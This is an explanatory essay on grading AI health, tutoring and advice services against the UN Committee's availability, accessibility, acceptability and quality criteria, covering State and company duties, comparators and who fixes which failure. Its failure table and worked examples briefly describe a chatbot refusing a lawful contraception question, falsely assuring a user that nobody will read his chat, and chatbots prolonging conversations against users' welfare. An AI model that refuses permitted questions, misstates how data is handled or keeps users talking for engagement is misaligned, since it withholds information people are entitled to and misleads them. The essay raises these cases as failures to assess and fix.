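# Grading AI tutoring, health information and advice services by availability, accessibility, acceptability and quality

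## What the four criteria are and where they come from

The United Nations Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights ("the Committee"), an expert body, uses four criteria to judge whether a country's health services fulfil the right to health: availability, accessibility, acceptability and quality. For education, it replaces quality with adaptability. The Committee wrote both lists around 2000, with clinics and schools in mind, and addressed them to States without mentioning AI.

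People now also use AI services for lessons, health information, and advice on law and benefits. An AI service here means a model together with the product, access terms and support through which people use it. The Committee's criteria are one possible way to grade these services. But the treaty behind the criteria places duties on States, not on the companies that train or sell models, so applying them directly to a company's chatbot extends them by analogy.

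### The treaty, the Committee and its comments

The treaty is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) ("the Covenant"). It came into force in 1976 and had 173 parties on 30 April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). The parties recognize everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health (article 12) and to education (article 13).

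Neither article contains all four criteria. Article 13 comes closer, because it requires secondary education to be "generally available and accessible to all" and allows the State to lay down minimum standards for schools. Article 12 contains none of the four words. It lists goals, such as controlling epidemic disease and assuring medical attention to everyone who falls sick, but doesn't define a sufficient health service.

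The Committee filled that gap with general comments, which draw on its experience of examining the progress reports that states must submit once they join the Covenant. *General Comments/Recommendations*, a page in the UN refugee agency's Refworld library, describes such comments as a treaty committee's published interpretation of human rights provisions. They carry weight with governments and courts but, unlike the Covenant, are not binding. Individuals can also bring complaints to the Committee under a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol, once they have exhausted the remedies in their own country. Some parties to the Covenant have not accepted this procedure, including the United Kingdom, according to Human Rights Tracker's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR)*.

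### The health criteria

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights presents the health criteria in paragraph 12 of its *General Comment No. 14* (2000) as "interrelated and essential elements" of the right to health.

Availability requires a State to have enough functioning health facilities, goods, services and programmes. A clinic without staff or medicines would not count. The precise nature of what is needed varies with the country's level of development, but the Committee names some things that must always be included: safe drinking water and sanitation, hospitals and clinics, essential drugs, and trained staff on salaries that are competitive within the country.

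Accessibility has four dimensions, which the Committee admits overlap:

- Non-discrimination: services must be open to all, in law and in fact, and especially to the most vulnerable or marginalized people.
- Physical accessibility: services must be within safe physical reach of every section of the population, including people in rural areas, and people with disabilities must be able to get into the buildings.
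- Economic accessibility: everyone must be able to afford the services, whether a public or a private body provides them, and health costs must not weigh disproportionately on poorer households.
- Information accessibility: people have the right to seek, receive and impart information and ideas about health, while their personal health data stay confidential.

The information dimension comes from the right to freedom of expression in article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the sister treaty. The Committee cites that article in a footnote and explains that it stresses information because the issue is of special importance to health. The right therefore covers asking for information and passing it on as well as receiving it.

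Acceptability means that services respect medical ethics and the culture of the people they serve, and are sensitive to gender and to the needs of different stages of life. Services must also be designed to respect confidentiality and improve the health of those concerned. Quality means that services are scientifically and medically appropriate and of good standard, which requires skilled personnel, approved and unexpired drugs, sound equipment, safe water and adequate sanitation.

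The last two criteria, acceptability and quality, overlap more than their names suggest. The Committee put improving people's health under acceptability, although it sounds like a matter of quality. Confidentiality is both a limit on information accessibility and part of acceptability.

### The education version

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights had adopted *General Comment No. 13* (1999) one session earlier. Paragraph 6 sets out the criteria for education "in all its forms and at all levels". Availability again means enough functioning institutions and programmes, with buildings, sanitation for both sexes, drinking water, trained teachers and teaching materials. The Committee adds that some institutions will also need a library, computers and information technology.

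Accessibility in education has three dimensions, compared with four in health. Non-discrimination is much the same as in health. Physical accessibility can mean a school at a reasonably convenient distance or access "via modern technology", with distance learning as the Committee's example. Economic accessibility closely follows the treaty text, which requires States to make primary education free and to introduce free secondary and higher education progressively.

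Acceptability covers the form and substance of education, including curricula and teaching methods, which students and, in appropriate cases, their parents must find relevant, culturally appropriate and of good quality. Education must also serve the aims in article 13, among them the full development of the human personality, and meet the State's minimum standards, regardless of what students and parents find acceptable. Adaptability requires education to be flexible enough to follow changes in society and to respond to students in their different social and cultural settings. The Committee makes the best interests of the student a primary consideration in applying all these criteria.

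| Place | Health (General Comment 14) | Education (General Comment 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Availability | Availability |
| 2 | Accessibility: non-discrimination, physical, economic, information | Accessibility: non-discrimination, physical, economic |
| 3 | Acceptability: medical ethics, culture, gender and stage of life, confidentiality | Acceptability: relevance, culture, good quality |
| 4 | Quality | Adaptability |

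There are two four-part tests, although people often speak of only one, and the difference has practical effects. From here on, "four-part test" means the health list and "education version" means the other. By analogy, a health chatbot that gives a wrong dose fails on quality under the four-part test, while an AI tutor that teaches wrong algebra fails on acceptability under the education version. An assessor who graded the tutor on the four-part test would have no obvious place to record that it cannot adjust to a struggling pupil. The education version does not cover the confidentiality of a pupil's data, so anyone who wants to grade a tutoring service on data handling has to find that requirement elsewhere.

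### Where the lists came from

The Committee writes in a footnote to General Comment 13 that its approach corresponds with its earlier work on housing and food, and with the work of the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education.

The housing list, from the early 1990s, had seven entries: security of tenure, availability of services and infrastructure, affordability, habitability, accessibility, location and cultural adequacy. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 12* (1999), on food, is much closer to the later four criteria. It requires food to be available in sufficient quantity and quality, free from harmful substances, acceptable within a given culture, and economically and physically accessible.

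The lists put the same requirements under different headings for different rights. Affordability had its own heading for housing and later became part of accessibility. Quality came under availability for food and acceptability for education, but had its own heading for health. The headings look like drafting choices that the Committee made for each right, not parts of a single theory. Whether a requirement is covered matters more to an assessor than which heading covers it.

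The Special Rapporteur was Katarina Tomaševski, an independent expert who reported to the UN Commission on Human Rights. In her preliminary report (United Nations, 1999), she arranged governments' obligations into a "4-A scheme": availability, accessibility, acceptability and adaptability. The Committee does not say in its footnote that it took the list from her, but its list has the same four words in the same order.

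Her scheme was more modest than its later use suggests. She labelled it tentative in the heading of that chapter, and it concerned only primary schools. Her explanations are also more concrete than the Committee's. On availability, she complained that enrolment, the figure most often used internationally, hides what a school is like. A pilot survey in the least developed countries had found that electricity or piped water was the exception, and that many children finished primary school without ever seeing a textbook in their mother tongue. Such schools were, in her terms, only nominally available.

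She divided the accessibility problem in two, separating children the school system has not reached from children it excludes. A nomadic child may be hard to reach. A refugee child is excluded if the country reserves education for citizens, and so is a child who uses a wheelchair and cannot get into the classroom. If the children without schooling share a characteristic such as sex, language or religion, the cause may be discrimination and not just a lack of capacity.

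For her, acceptability included minimum standards, parents' convictions, the language of instruction and school discipline. She derived adaptability from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which emphasises the best interests of the individual child, so the school system has to keep adjusting to the children. She used the scheme again in her report the next year (United Nations, 2000), applying availability to private schools and the case law on State funding for them. Meanwhile, the Committee had extended the scheme from primary schools to education at every level.

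### What States have to do

The criteria describe a good health or education system without specifying who must act. The Committee specifies this through three duties of the State. General Comment 12 traces the first version of these duties to a UN study on the right to food, published in 1989. The duty to respect requires the State not to interfere with people's enjoyment of a right. The duty to protect requires it to stop others from interfering. The duty to fulfil requires it to take positive measures, both by making it easier for people to realize the right and by providing for those who cannot do so themselves for reasons beyond their control. For health, the Committee added health promotion to the duty to fulfil, citing its importance in the work of the World Health Organization and others.

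Under General Comment 14, States have different duties to respect, protect and fulfil when it comes to health information. To respect, a State should not censor, withhold or intentionally misrepresent the information. To protect, it should ensure that third parties do not limit people's access to it. To fulfil, it has to spread appropriate information and support people in making informed choices. Private providers fall under the duty to protect, which requires States to ensure that privatization of the health sector does not threaten any of the four criteria. In the Committee's view, businesses also have responsibilities, though only States are accountable under the Covenant.

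The Committee uses examples from education to show how a State's duties to respect, protect and fulfil apply to the criteria. A State respects availability by not closing private schools. It protects accessibility by ensuring that parents and employers do not keep girls out of school, and it fulfils adaptability by designing and funding curricula that reflect students' current needs.

Under article 2 of the Covenant, each State undertakes to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards fully realizing the rights over time, which is known as progressive realization. In *CESCR General Comment No. 3* (1990), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts this as a "necessary flexibility device" but reads into it a duty to move as expeditiously and effectively as possible. A poor State may therefore be slow without violating the Covenant, but a State that could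 do more and is unwilling to is in violation. A State that takes a retrogressive measure, a deliberate step that lowers the existing enjoyment of a right, has to prove that it first considered all alternatives with the greatest care and that the measure is justified even with full use of its resources.

In article 2, the parties "guarantee" that people will exercise the rights without discrimination. The Committee reads this as an obligation that applies fully and immediately, whatever the State's resources. Tomaševski had taken the same position. In support, the Committee argues that many measures against discrimination cost little because they consist of changing laws or spreading information. The treaty names language and property among the prohibited grounds, along with race, sex, religion and others. Its list ends with "other status" and does not mention disability, health status or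 sexual orientation, but the Committee adds these for health by interpretation.

The Committee also holds that every State has core obligations to secure at least the minimum essential level of each right. For education, these include access to public institutions without discrimination and primary education for all. For health, they include access to services without discrimination, essential drugs, fair distribution of facilities, and a national health strategy with indicators and benchmarks.

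The Committee has not been consistent on whether poverty can excuse a State that fails to meet its minimum obligations. In General Comment 3, it wrote that any assessment must take account of resource constraints, and that a State may cite a lack of resources if it shows that it made every effort to meet those obligations as a priority. It repeated that position for food in 1999. A year later, in General Comment 14, it said that a State cannot justify failing to meet the core health obligations "under any circumstances whatsoever". The earlier position fits the treaty better, because the treaty ties each State's effort to its available resources and does not mention core obligations.

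The strict rule refers to the obligations in paragraph 43. Education and access to information about a community's main health problems are in paragraph 44, among obligations of "comparable priority". So even on the Committee's strictest reading, health information is a high priority but does not clearly fall under the ban on excuses.

Both lists open with the qualification that their precise application depends on the conditions in each State. The elements stay the same, but what satisfies them can vary. For example, only some schools need computers. A service that is sufficient in one country may fall short in another, so a grade from one does not carry over to the other without a new assessment of local conditions.

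## Deciding what is graded and who answers for it

Before applying any criterion, an assessor has to decide what to grade, who answers for a failure, and which alternative to compare the service with. Each of these decisions can change the verdict on the same AI.

### A model, a product or a programme

Suppose one company trains a language model, a second builds a health chatbot on it, and a health ministry offers the chatbot to patients through its clinics. An assessor could grade any of the three, but the criteria fit some better than others. The model alone can give right or wrong answers, but it has no opening hours, helpline or rules on who sees a patient's record. An assessor can check whether the chatbot has these features. Availability in General Comment 14 means enough facilities, goods and services within the country, which only the ministry's programme, together with the rest of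 the health system, could provide.

The programme is therefore closest to what the Committee had in mind, but the product is easier to test. A grade for one does not carry over to the other, because a sound chatbot can belong to a bad programme, for example if the clinics it refers people to have closed. For most purposes, it is best to grade a product in the form that a particular group of people can use. The assessor should also note the version and the date, because companies often replace their models.

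In education it can be hard to say what the product is. In *Artificial intelligence in education*, Farida Shaheed (2024) found about 80 AI applications in the submissions she received as UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education. Students and teachers also adapt general-purpose AI to their own needs, often without permission. Some authorities respond by vetting products. Ontario schools, for example, may use only AI tools that have been approved for quality and teaching value. But pupils may still use a general chatbot at home, and an assessor who grades only approved tools will miss that use.

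### Who answers for a failure

Three parties may share the blame when a health chatbot gives a wrong dose. The developer trained the model that made the error. The deployer, which offers the service to users, may have chosen the model without testing it. The State may have let the service operate without rules.

The easy case is a ministry that deploys the chatbot itself. The State is then the provider, and its duties under the Covenant apply directly. They can also apply when a company does the work. In the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 24* (2017), on business activities, the Committee lists three situations in which a State may be directly responsible for what a company does:

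- The company acts on the State's instructions or under its control, as may happen under a public contract.
- The company exercises governmental authority, either because the law empowers it or because the official authorities are absent.
- The State acknowledges the company's conduct and adopts it as its own.

A contractor that runs a benefits chatbot to a ministry's specifications could fall into the first group, though the Committee itself has not applied its rule to AI in this way.

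A company's own chatbot is a harder case because the Covenant binds only States. Companies do not report to the Committee, and users cannot complain to it about a company. The criteria also assume powers that only a State has, such as taxing people and placing clinics across a territory. One objection is therefore that marking a private chatbot as "failing the right to health" mistakes a treaty obligation for a product standard. The objection is right about the treaty, but four UN texts limit what follows from it.

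The first is paragraph 42 of General Comment 14, in which the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives businesses responsibilities but holds only States accountable. This support is weak because the paragraph does not spell out what a business has to do, and its only instruction is to States, which should provide an environment in which others can meet their responsibilities.

Paragraph 35, on the duty to protect, is more useful to the assessor. States must ensure equal access to health services that third parties provide, control the marketing of medical equipment and medicines, and ensure that health professionals meet standards of education, skill and ethics. Under paragraph 51, a State violates the right to health if it fails to regulate corporations to prevent them from violating others' right to health. A dangerous private chatbot can therefore be evidence against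 the government that tolerated it. However, the Committee was writing in 2000, and whether a chatbot counts as a health service or as medical equipment is a matter of interpretation.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies themselves. Tlaleng Mofokeng (2023), in *Digital innovation, technologies and the right to health*, a report she wrote as UN Special Rapporteur on the right to health, sets out what they expect of technology companies. A company should:

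- commit itself publicly to respecting human rights;
- carry out due diligence, which means identifying, preventing and mitigating its effects on human rights and accounting for how it deals with them;
- have a process for remedying any harm that it causes or contributes to.

These expectations hold even where national law is weak or the government is unwilling to enforce it. The developer of a health chatbot would have to look for dangerous dosing errors before release, correct them and give injured users a way to seek a remedy. But the Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and a company does not break international law by ignoring them.

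The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has since applied the Guiding Principles to AI in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025). The Working Group addresses public and private organisations that procure AI, not those that develop it, as Sanchez-Graells (2025) points out in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*. Its guidance therefore concerns a school or clinic that buys a chatbot more than the company that trained the model. The Working Group also sees States moving from voluntary guidelines towards binding legislation, according to ReliefWeb's press release on the report, *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*.

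The best support for grading private services comes from General Comment 24. The Committee says it deals with companies only indirectly, but States must pass laws that require companies to carry out human rights due diligence. The Covenant does not forbid privatization, but private providers should face "public service obligations". For water and electricity, the Committee's examples include universal coverage, continuity, pricing, quality and user participation. States must always regulate private actors so that their services are accessible to all, adequate, regularly assessed and adapted to the public's changing needs. The Committee also wants individuals to have a right to help assess whether privatized services are adequate. So although the Covenant does not bind the company, the State must make sure someone checks the company's service against requirements much like the four criteria.

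In General Comment 24, the Committee also reads the Covenant as requiring a State to take steps to prevent harm in other countries by companies based on its territory, because the Covenant's obligations contain no general territorial limit. This duty could apply to an AI developer's home government, but only if that government has joined the Covenant. The United States, where many of the largest developers are based, has signed but not ratified it. In any case, a user's own government keeps its duty to protect, and can breach it by neglecting reasonable measures that could have prevented a foreseeable harm, even when the harm also had other causes.

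These texts do not establish that a company violates the Covenant when its chatbot gives bad advice, that the four-part test is a legal standard for products, or that the developer of a general-purpose model is a health provider. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility is to respect rights. This covers harm from bad advice, discrimination or leaked records, but not fulfilling a right by supplying every village or setting a price that everyone can afford. An assessor can record a private chatbot's high price as a failure of economic accessibility, but the State, rather than the company, has to answer for people left without an affordable service.

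National law may go further than the Covenant. The Committee notes that people in some countries can sue businesses directly over economic and social rights, and cites a 2017 judgment in which South Africa's Constitutional Court imposed positive duties on a property owner. An assessor in such a country should check national law before concluding that a company has no legal duty.

### Compared with what

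The comparator is whatever users would have without the AI service, which may be a professional, a web search or nothing. In an invented example, a health chatbot gives sound advice in 80 of every 100 cases, wherever it is used. One group of users lives in a district with no doctor, where people who fall ill search the web. The other group lives in a city with many doctors, but some users there cannot afford a visit.

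| Users | What they would use instead | Sound advice per 100 cases without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District residents | Web search | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| City residents who can see a doctor | Doctor | 95 | 80 | −15 |
| City residents who cannot pay | Web search | 60 | 80 | +20 |

The chatbot's answers are equally good in every row, but it helps two of the groups and harms the one in the second row. That harm occurs only if people use the chatbot instead of the doctor. If they use it to prepare for an appointment, they may lose nothing.

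The third row shows that the comparator depends on the user as well as the place. A nearby doctor may not be a real alternative for someone who cannot afford the visit or is afraid to go. Mofokeng reports that young adults in Ghana, Kenya and Viet Nam who had experienced discrimination in health care, for example over their age or sexual orientation, valued being able to find health information anonymously online. An assessor therefore has to find out what each group would do without the service, which cannot be determined by counting the doctors in a city.

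"Better than nothing" is a poor standard for a pass because almost any service can meet it. In the district, 20 people in every 100 still get unsound advice, and the gain of 20 looks large only because the district has no doctor. If the government closed the last pharmacy, leaving people with even less to fall back on, the chatbot's advantage would grow. A State could therefore improve its AI service's grade by neglecting other services.

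Under the Committee's criteria, the quality of a service is not measured against the alternatives. The quality requirement in General Comment 14 does not mention them. Local conditions affect how the criteria apply, but they do not make a wrong dose appropriate in a poor district. Progressive realization supports the same conclusion, because a chatbot may be a step towards full enjoyment of the right but does not end the State's obligation to keep making progress.

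In General Comment 24, the Committee warns that poorly regulated private schools may fall below minimum standards while giving States a "convenient excuse" not to meet their own duties. A cheap chatbot could give the same excuse to a government that does not want to pay for doctors. Mofokeng cautions that adopting digital tools should not lead States to divest from medical facilities, including in rural areas. She adds that digitization can be expensive and can draw money from other priorities. If a ministry closes a clinic to pay for a chatbot, the chatbot should be compared with that clinic.

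The comparator is still worth keeping. A regulator who banned the chatbot in the district because it was worse than a doctor would leave people there with the web search, and 20 more in every 100 would get unsound advice. Graders should therefore record two results. The comparison with what people have now helps to decide whether they should use the service today, and the check against the criteria shows whether it is good enough. The State should also be compared with what it could provide if it used the maximum of its available resources. The chatbot in the district might be better than what people have now but fail the criteria, and the government might have to explain why it has not provided something better.

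### Two UN reports that use the criteria

Mofokeng's and Shaheed's reports are the nearest precedents for grading AI services in this way. Both are readings by independent experts, not law.

Mofokeng presented her report to the Human Rights Council in 2023. She based it on published research and submissions from governments, organisations and experts, and did no testing of her own. The report covers digital health as a whole, including telemedicine, text-message services, hotlines and AI for diagnosis. Its central chapter discusses availability, accessibility, acceptability and quality, and divides accessibility into the Committee's four dimensions. She lists benefits and risks under each criterion. Under availability, for example, she notes that remote care can help people on waiting lists, but that people in rural areas and older adults may lack a smartphone or a connection.

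Mofokeng does not grade any particular system. The closest she comes is a case study of digital contact tracing, which governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic to find people who had been near an infected person. Before the tools were widely introduced, there was little empirical evidence that they worked, and health officials relied on mathematical models instead. Two years later, some studies found a benefit and others found no evidence of one. Mofokeng discusses this under quality, but her finding concerns a type of tool, and she does not pass or fail it. She judges digital tools overall to be "not all good and not all bad".

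Shaheed submitted her report to the UN General Assembly in 2024, after consulting experts in Geneva and receiving 83 responses to a questionnaire. She uses the education version of the framework and adds accountability as a fifth element. She writes that most of the claimed evidence that AI tools work comes from their developers, and that studies in ordinary classrooms are rare. Because independent research is lacking, she says she can review only the tools' claimed purposes and potential implications. This rules out grading the quality of teaching, which would require evidence of what pupils learned.

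Shaheed also uses the criteria less in her report than its introduction suggests. She organises the chapter on opportunities around them, placing personalized lessons under availability, and tools for disabled pupils and minority languages under accessibility. The chapter on risks follows other themes, such as privatization, privacy and the role of teachers. She uses "accountability" in two senses. In the first chapter it covers data that help schools to follow pupils' progress, while later it means that those who design and deploy AI should answer for harm. She places responsibility primarily on States but extends it to companies, among others, and wants companies that supply schools to let any third party audit their systems in full. An outside assessor would need such access to find out why a service fails.

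Shaheed does report serious findings about individual systems. An early-warning system in Wisconsin used test scores, disciplinary records, race and other data to predict which students would drop out. A study of millions of its predictions found a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The system had not improved the graduation chances of the students it labelled high risk. Nevada used an algorithm to redefine which students counted as "at risk", and the number eligible for extra State funding fell from 288,000 to 63,000 in a year. She cites these cases as reasons for caution and does not score either system against the criteria.

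The two reports show that assessors can use the criteria to sort evidence about AI, but the reports give no thresholds, weights or worked example of a verdict. They also don't settle what an AI service should be compared with. Mofokeng compares digital mental health care with in-person treatment, and Shaheed wants AI to bring "added value" to education, but neither says how much worse than a professional a service may be.

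### Statements from 2025 and 2026

The Committee has not yet filled these gaps. Its General Comment 27, adopted in 2025, concerns the environment. In his blog post *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, Surasky (2025) criticised it for leaving out AI. The Committee then chose armed conflict as the subject of its next general comment (UN Geneva, 2025).

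In February 2026, the Committee held "an initial reflection" on AI and economic, social and cultural rights, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026). That summary mentions no resulting statement. The Committee expected to meet again in October 2026 but had been unable to confirm the dates because of the UN's financial crisis.

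Other UN experts have been more active, though on related rights. Irene Khan, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, presented a report on governing the digital sphere in the age of AI in June 2026, according to GICJ (2026), a human rights organisation in Geneva. On children's rights, 5Rights Foundation (2026), which campaigns for children's rights online, points to a Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child and to a 2021 general comment by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The general comment explains how States' duties to respect, protect and fulfil apply in the digital world, including to AI, so an assessor of a tutoring service for children can cite a treaty committee on this point. For a health chatbot used by adults, the criteria come from General Comment 14, which does not discuss AI. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural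 Rights does discuss AI in its 2020 general comment on science, but applying the health criteria to the chatbot remains a matter of interpretation.

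## Separating what the model must say from what the deployment must supply

Output requirements depend on the model's answers, while deployment requirements depend on the conditions of the service, such as its cost, connection, interface, data handling or human backup. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose breaches an output requirement, and one that nobody in the district can afford breaches a deployment requirement. Both fail the four-part test, but different people have to fix them. This distinction is an extension by analogy from the wording of the Committee's two general comments. Neither comment makes it, and it binds no State or company.

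### Finding the smallest cure

An assessor can sort failures by asking what smallest change would cure each one and who can make that change. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe one failure as it affects a particular group of users. "Bad for older people" is too vague, but "older people cannot read the small text" is specific enough.
2. Imagine faultless answers, with everything else unchanged. If that would cure the failure, it is an output failure.
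3. Imagine a free, private and easily reached service that gives the same answers as before. If that would cure the failure, it is a deployment failure. If neither step 2 nor step 3 would cure it, there are probably two failures, which need separate entries.
4. Look for the smallest real change that would work. It may lie in the model's training or instructions, in the product around the model, in the network and its price, or in a public institution such as a clinic or school.
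5. Name the party that can make the change.

The instructions a model receives before the user's first message are usually the easiest place to look. A deployer can often write them, while retraining the model is mostly up to its developer. The party that can make a change may not be the one with the legal duty. For example, a State cannot edit a company's model, but it still has to regulate the service.

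A single service can need changes to both its model and its deployment, because fixing one does not solve problems in the other. Digital Green's FarmerChat gives small farmers advice on crops and livestock. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, describes three improvements to the service. Further training of the model raised its average recall, a measure of how much of the correct advice it retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5 in one test on crops. Removing a lengthy registration form improved sign-up completion by 21 percent. When a phone company waived data charges for the service, queries rose by 31 percent, though the waiver may not have caused the whole rise.

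### The elements of both tests

The table applies the procedure to the elements of the four-part test and the education version. Each row gives typical failures, so an unusual failure may belong elsewhere.

| Element | Falls on | Example of a failure | Smallest cure | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (both tests) | Deployment | The service is often offline | Add capacity | Deployer or State |
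| Staff, supplies, water and sanitation (both tests) | Deployment | The clinic or school behind the service has no trained staff | Hire and equip | State |
| Non-discrimination (both tests) | Both | One group gets worse answers; refugees lack the document needed to sign up | Retrain the model; change the sign-up | Developer; deployer |
| Physical access (both tests) | Mostly deployment | A village has no signal; a blind user cannot operate the app | Extend coverage; repair the app | Phone company or State; deployer |
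| Affordability (both tests) | Both | Data charges are too high; the advice mentions only a costly drug | Cut the charges; instruct the model to include cheaper options | Phone company or State; deployer |
| Seeking, receiving and imparting information (health) | Mostly output | The model refuses a lawful question about contraception | Change its instructions or training | Deployer or developer |
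| Confidentiality (health) | Both | Company staff can read old chats; the model asks for a name it does not need | Limit storage and access; change the instructions | Deployer and developer |
| Medical ethics (health) | Mostly output | The model presses a user to accept a treatment | Change its instructions or training | Deployer or developer |
| Respect for culture (both tests) | Mostly output | Diet advice ignores a religious fast | Change its instructions or training | Deployer or developer |
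| Gender and stage of life (health) | Mostly output | A teenager gets advice meant for adults | Change its instructions or training | Deployer or developer |
| Improving health (health) | Both | The advice is sound but the user cannot act on it | Suggest steps the user can take; provide the care | Deployer; State |
| Scientific and medical appropriateness (health) | Mostly output | The dose is wrong | Supply current guidelines or retrain | Deployer or developer |
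| Relevance and good quality of teaching (education) | Mostly output | The algebra is wrong | Change the instructions or retrain | Deployer or developer |
| Aims of education and State minimum standards (education) | Mostly output | Lessons leave out part of the curriculum | Supply the curriculum to the model | Deployer |
| Adaptability (education) | Both | The tutor repeats one explanation; the school cannot update the lessons | Change the instructions; open the settings | Deployer |

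Five elements depend on both the model and the deployment. Non-discrimination is one of them because a group can lose out through worse answers from the model or through sign-up rules that exclude it, and fixing one problem does not fix the other.

Affordability depends partly on prices that the deployer, the phone company or the State can change, but the model also affects what people pay. The same answer can cost more to produce in one language than in another, and a model may recommend a treatment that the user cannot afford when a cheaper one would do.

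Confidentiality depends mainly on what the companies store and who can see it. The model also affects confidentiality when it asks for personal details it does not need for its answer. Instructions to the model can stop such questions but cannot protect details the user volunteers.

Adaptability, as the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights defines it, can also fail because of the model's answers or the product built around them. If a tutor cannot find another way to explain fractions, its answers are at fault. If the country changes its curriculum and the school has no means of updating the tutor, the product is at fault.

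Improving health depends on both what the model says and what the deployment supplies, because the model can give sound advice that users can't act on. More practical advice may be enough for some users, but others need a doctor or a drug that only the health system can provide.

### Three failures worked through

#### An answer the user cannot read

A man who reads only Somali asks a health chatbot about his cough, and it gives him a correct answer in English. If the model writes good Somali but the product is set to English, the deployer can fix this with an instruction or a language menu. If the model's Somali is poor, the developer has to improve the model or the deployer has to choose another. If the man could not read, he would need a spoken answer, which is also a change to the product.

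The same problem therefore has three possible remedies, and the assessor has to test the model in Somali before deciding who is responsible. A test of medical accuracy in English would miss the problem. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a public-service chatbot gives accurate information in a format that people with disabilities cannot use. In both cases, the assessor should record a failure of accessibility even though the facts are right.

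#### A referral to a clinic that does not exist

A chatbot tells a pregnant woman with heavy bleeding to go to a maternity clinic at once. The advice is medically correct, but her district has no such clinic. If the chatbot invented a clinic's name and address, that part of its output was wrong, and the deployer could connect the chatbot to an official list of clinics. If the list is out of date, whoever keeps it has to correct it. Neither change would get the woman treated, because her district would still have no maternity clinic.

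Only a public institution can fix that failure, by opening a clinic or arranging transport to one. In General Comment 14, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets the treaty's provision on maternal and child health to include access to information and to the "resources necessary to act on that information", so correct advice meets only part of the requirement.

This case also shows a danger in looking for the smallest change. The deployer could instruct the chatbot to warn that the nearest clinic is 80 kilometres away. That is worth doing because it may save the woman a wasted journey, but she would still have no care within reach. The assessor should record two separate failures, naming the deployer for the misleading referral and the State for the missing clinic.

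#### A private disclosure in company logs

A user tells a chatbot that he has HIV and asks about side effects. He gets sound, respectful advice, but the company keeps the conversation in its logs, where employees can read it. Better answers would not protect his privacy, so this is a deployment failure. The smallest fix is to keep the logs for less time and restrict who can open them.

Two companies may have to delete a user's messages, because if the deployer's product sends each message to the developer's servers, both may hold a copy. The deployer can provide for the deletion of both copies in its contract with the developer, and the State can require this by law. But deleting everything immediately could leave a user harmed by bad advice without the record they may need to prove it.

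If the model falsely assures the user that nobody else will see the conversation, the assessor should also record an output failure. Correcting the assurance would not fix the storage problem.

### Two errors in giving credit

Suppose 100 people in a district need health advice. One service reaches 10 of them and gives sound advice to 9, while another reaches 90 and gives sound advice to 45.

An assessor who looks only at the answers would favor the smaller service, which is right 90 percent of the time, and overlook the 90 people who get nothing from it. Judging by reach alone would favor the larger service, although it gives unsound advice to 45 people. The larger service also wins by 45 to 9 if the assessor counts everyone who gets sound advice, but that count leaves out the people it misleads. To improve, the smaller service needs a better connection, a lower price or more capacity, while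 the larger one needs a better model.

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), a guide for people who build AI tools for low- and middle-income countries, warns that a product with perfect responses is "worthless if it fails to engage users" and that students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning.

Engagement is a poor measure of access. Low use may mean that people cannot afford the service, or that they got a good answer and left. Long use can be a warning sign. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for the social behaviour of chatbots, includes the principle that models should not prolong conversations when this may undermine the user's welfare, and links it to cases of harm. To grade accessibility, an assessor should instead count the people who can use the service when they need it.

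Reach and quality need separate entries, as FarmerChat illustrates. It serves around 1.6 million farmers in six countries, but its recall improved much more for some crops than for others. In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten users said they had acted on its advice. This makes the quality of the advice more important, but it doesn't show that the advice was good. Digital Green is running randomized trials to test whether the service improves farmers' lives.

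### Support and criticism from layered evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) divide evaluation into three layers. For false information, they would test how often a system produces it (capability), whether people believe it (human interaction), and how it affects public trust in shared media (systemic impact). They think developers are best placed to test capability, companies that build applications to test human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies to test systemic impact. Most of the evaluations they surveyed, published up to October 2023, tested only capability.

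The Center for Global Development's playbook has four levels, each with its own specialists:

| Level | Question | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the system perform as intended? | Engineers |
| Product | Does it engage and retain users? | Product managers |
| User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | User researchers and behavioural scientists |
| Impact | Does it improve outcomes such as learning or health? | Economists and other social scientists, ideally independent |

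IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* describes the product level differently, as whether users can access, understand and meaningfully interact with the tool. That is closer to the Committee's idea of accessibility. IDinsight also wants evaluators to add process evaluations, which check whether the right people do the right things at the right time. For a chatbot that refers patients, this would include checking what happens when they arrive at the clinic.

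These schemes support the basic division, but they classify tests by what the tests measure, while the table above classifies failures by who can fix them. Neither scheme was written to apply the Committee's criteria. The case for placing an element on one side or the other therefore still rests on the wording of the general comments.

Weidinger and colleagues also give a reason to distrust neat divisions. They describe the boundaries between their layers as gradual and draw on a lesson from safety engineering. In older industries, engineers could inspect each component and add up the results. That method fails where people and software interact freely, because the combination can cause harm even when every component works.

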